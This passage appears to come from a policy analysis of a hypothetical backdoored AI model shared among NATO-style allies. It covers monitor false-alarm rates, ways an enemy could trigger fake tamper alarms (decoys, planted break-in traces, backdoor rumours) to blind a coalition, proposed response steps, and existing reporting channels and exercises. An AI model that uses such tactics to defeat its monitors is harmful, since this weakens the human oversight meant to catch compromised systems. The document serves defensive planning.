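If tampering happened once in five years, the coalition would see about 43 false alarms for each real one. If every alarm triggered full disconnection, somebody would soon turn the monitor off.

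An enemy could also trigger alarms deliberately. It might park decoys that make A's and B's models disagree, leave obvious traces of a break-in on one of B's computers, or spread a rumour that B-2 has a backdoor. If the coalition always disconnected in response, the enemy could blind it an hour before an attack without tampering with the model.

A reasonable compromise is to let the software take a small, reversible step by itself and leave the large one to a commander. After an ambiguous alarm, it could mark new reports as doubtful and keep them out of targeting, much as N-MSS handles images that a country has barred from that use. Analysts would still see the reports. An officer would then have an hour to restore the model, disconnect it or switch to the fallback. Disconnecting it might require a second kind of evidence, such as a changed file as well as a fall in accuracy. An enemy could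 still cause delay with a fake alarm, but would gain much less from it.

A commander who depends on the model for tomorrow's attack may find reasons to trust it. C's commander should therefore be able to stop C's copy without the joint commander's consent, and the head of security should be able to appeal to someone outside the operation.

### Reporting channels and exercises

If the incident happened to three real NATO members, B would have places to send its warning. A 2023 version of NATO's *Cyber defence* describes points of contact with the cyber defence authority in each member's capital, and a memorandum of understanding on exchanging information and assistance. NATO's communications agency, NCIA, runs a central hub that handles incidents affecting NATO and passes on information about them, according to its *Cyber security*. NCIA has also announced that it can now identify software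 vulnerabilities and catalogue them in a common European scheme. The scheme would help with a flaw in the program that runs B-2, but is less suited to a backdoor in one set of weights.

Digital Watch's *NATO allies strengthen cyber defenses against critical infrastructure threats* describes an exercise in April 2025 in which 20 allies practised exchanging information in real time and making joint decisions after cyber incidents. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, notes that the help members give each other after such incidents is voluntary.

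NATO's general security rules require members to report a suspected compromise of its classified information, so B might have to report the breach if the training computers held classified NATO pictures. But such a report would be about exposed information, while C urgently needs to know that the weights may have changed.

Cyber Coalition, NATO's main cyber defence exercise, comes closest to rehearsing the decisions in the invented incident. The Record's *Amid rising threats, NATO holds its largest-ever cyberdefense exercise* describes seven storylines in 2025, with attacks on targets including power plants, fuel depots and commercial satellites. Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, reports that participants had to decide which partners to inform, when to alert NATO and when to share military intelligence with the police. The 2026 exercise drew more than 1,800 people, up from about 1,300.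 UNN reports that they practised responding to attacks on systems in their own countries, whereas participants in earlier years had defended imaginary ones. The public accounts don't mention a compromised AI model in either year.

CWIX, NATO's annual exercise for testing whether systems can work together, brought more than 4,000 participants from 46 nations to Poland in June 2026 for over 30,000 tests, according to NATO Allied Command Transformation (2026). Engineers found faults that appeared only when many countries' systems were connected, and the UK Ministry of Defence's *CWIX 2026* (2026) adds that teams recorded the lessons immediately. Neither account describes withdrawing a bad model. NCIA's *NATO teams up with Norway and Iceland* reports that NATO has also used AI in other exercises, including Locked Shields in April 2026. Participants there tried out new AI tools, which is different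 from practising what to do when an enemy has altered one.

The newest promise to share alerts is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, a product of civilian diplomacy. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives its text and lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories. Six of the governments belong to NATO: Britain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The United States is not on the list. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning. They call rapid alert systems essential and see value in sharing timely information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents".

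B's breach would probably count as a serious cyber incident, but the text sets no deadline and doesn't mention armed forces. The signatories agree only that it is worth exploring whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the call lacks enforcement power. The developers also promise to be able to shut down models "within their control", which would help with a model on the company's own servers but not with weights that B has copied to C.

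As far as is publicly known, none of these channels, exercises or promises requires anyone to report a compromised AI model, sets a deadline for reporting it or includes a rehearsed procedure for withdrawing it. Classified arrangements may exist. If they don't, CWIX would be a good place to start rehearsing withdrawals, because the systems are already connected and the engineers work in the same place. One country could send out the hash of a harmless test model and declare the model compromised. The organisers could then time how long the others take to find every copy, return to the previous version and list the reports they need to recheck.
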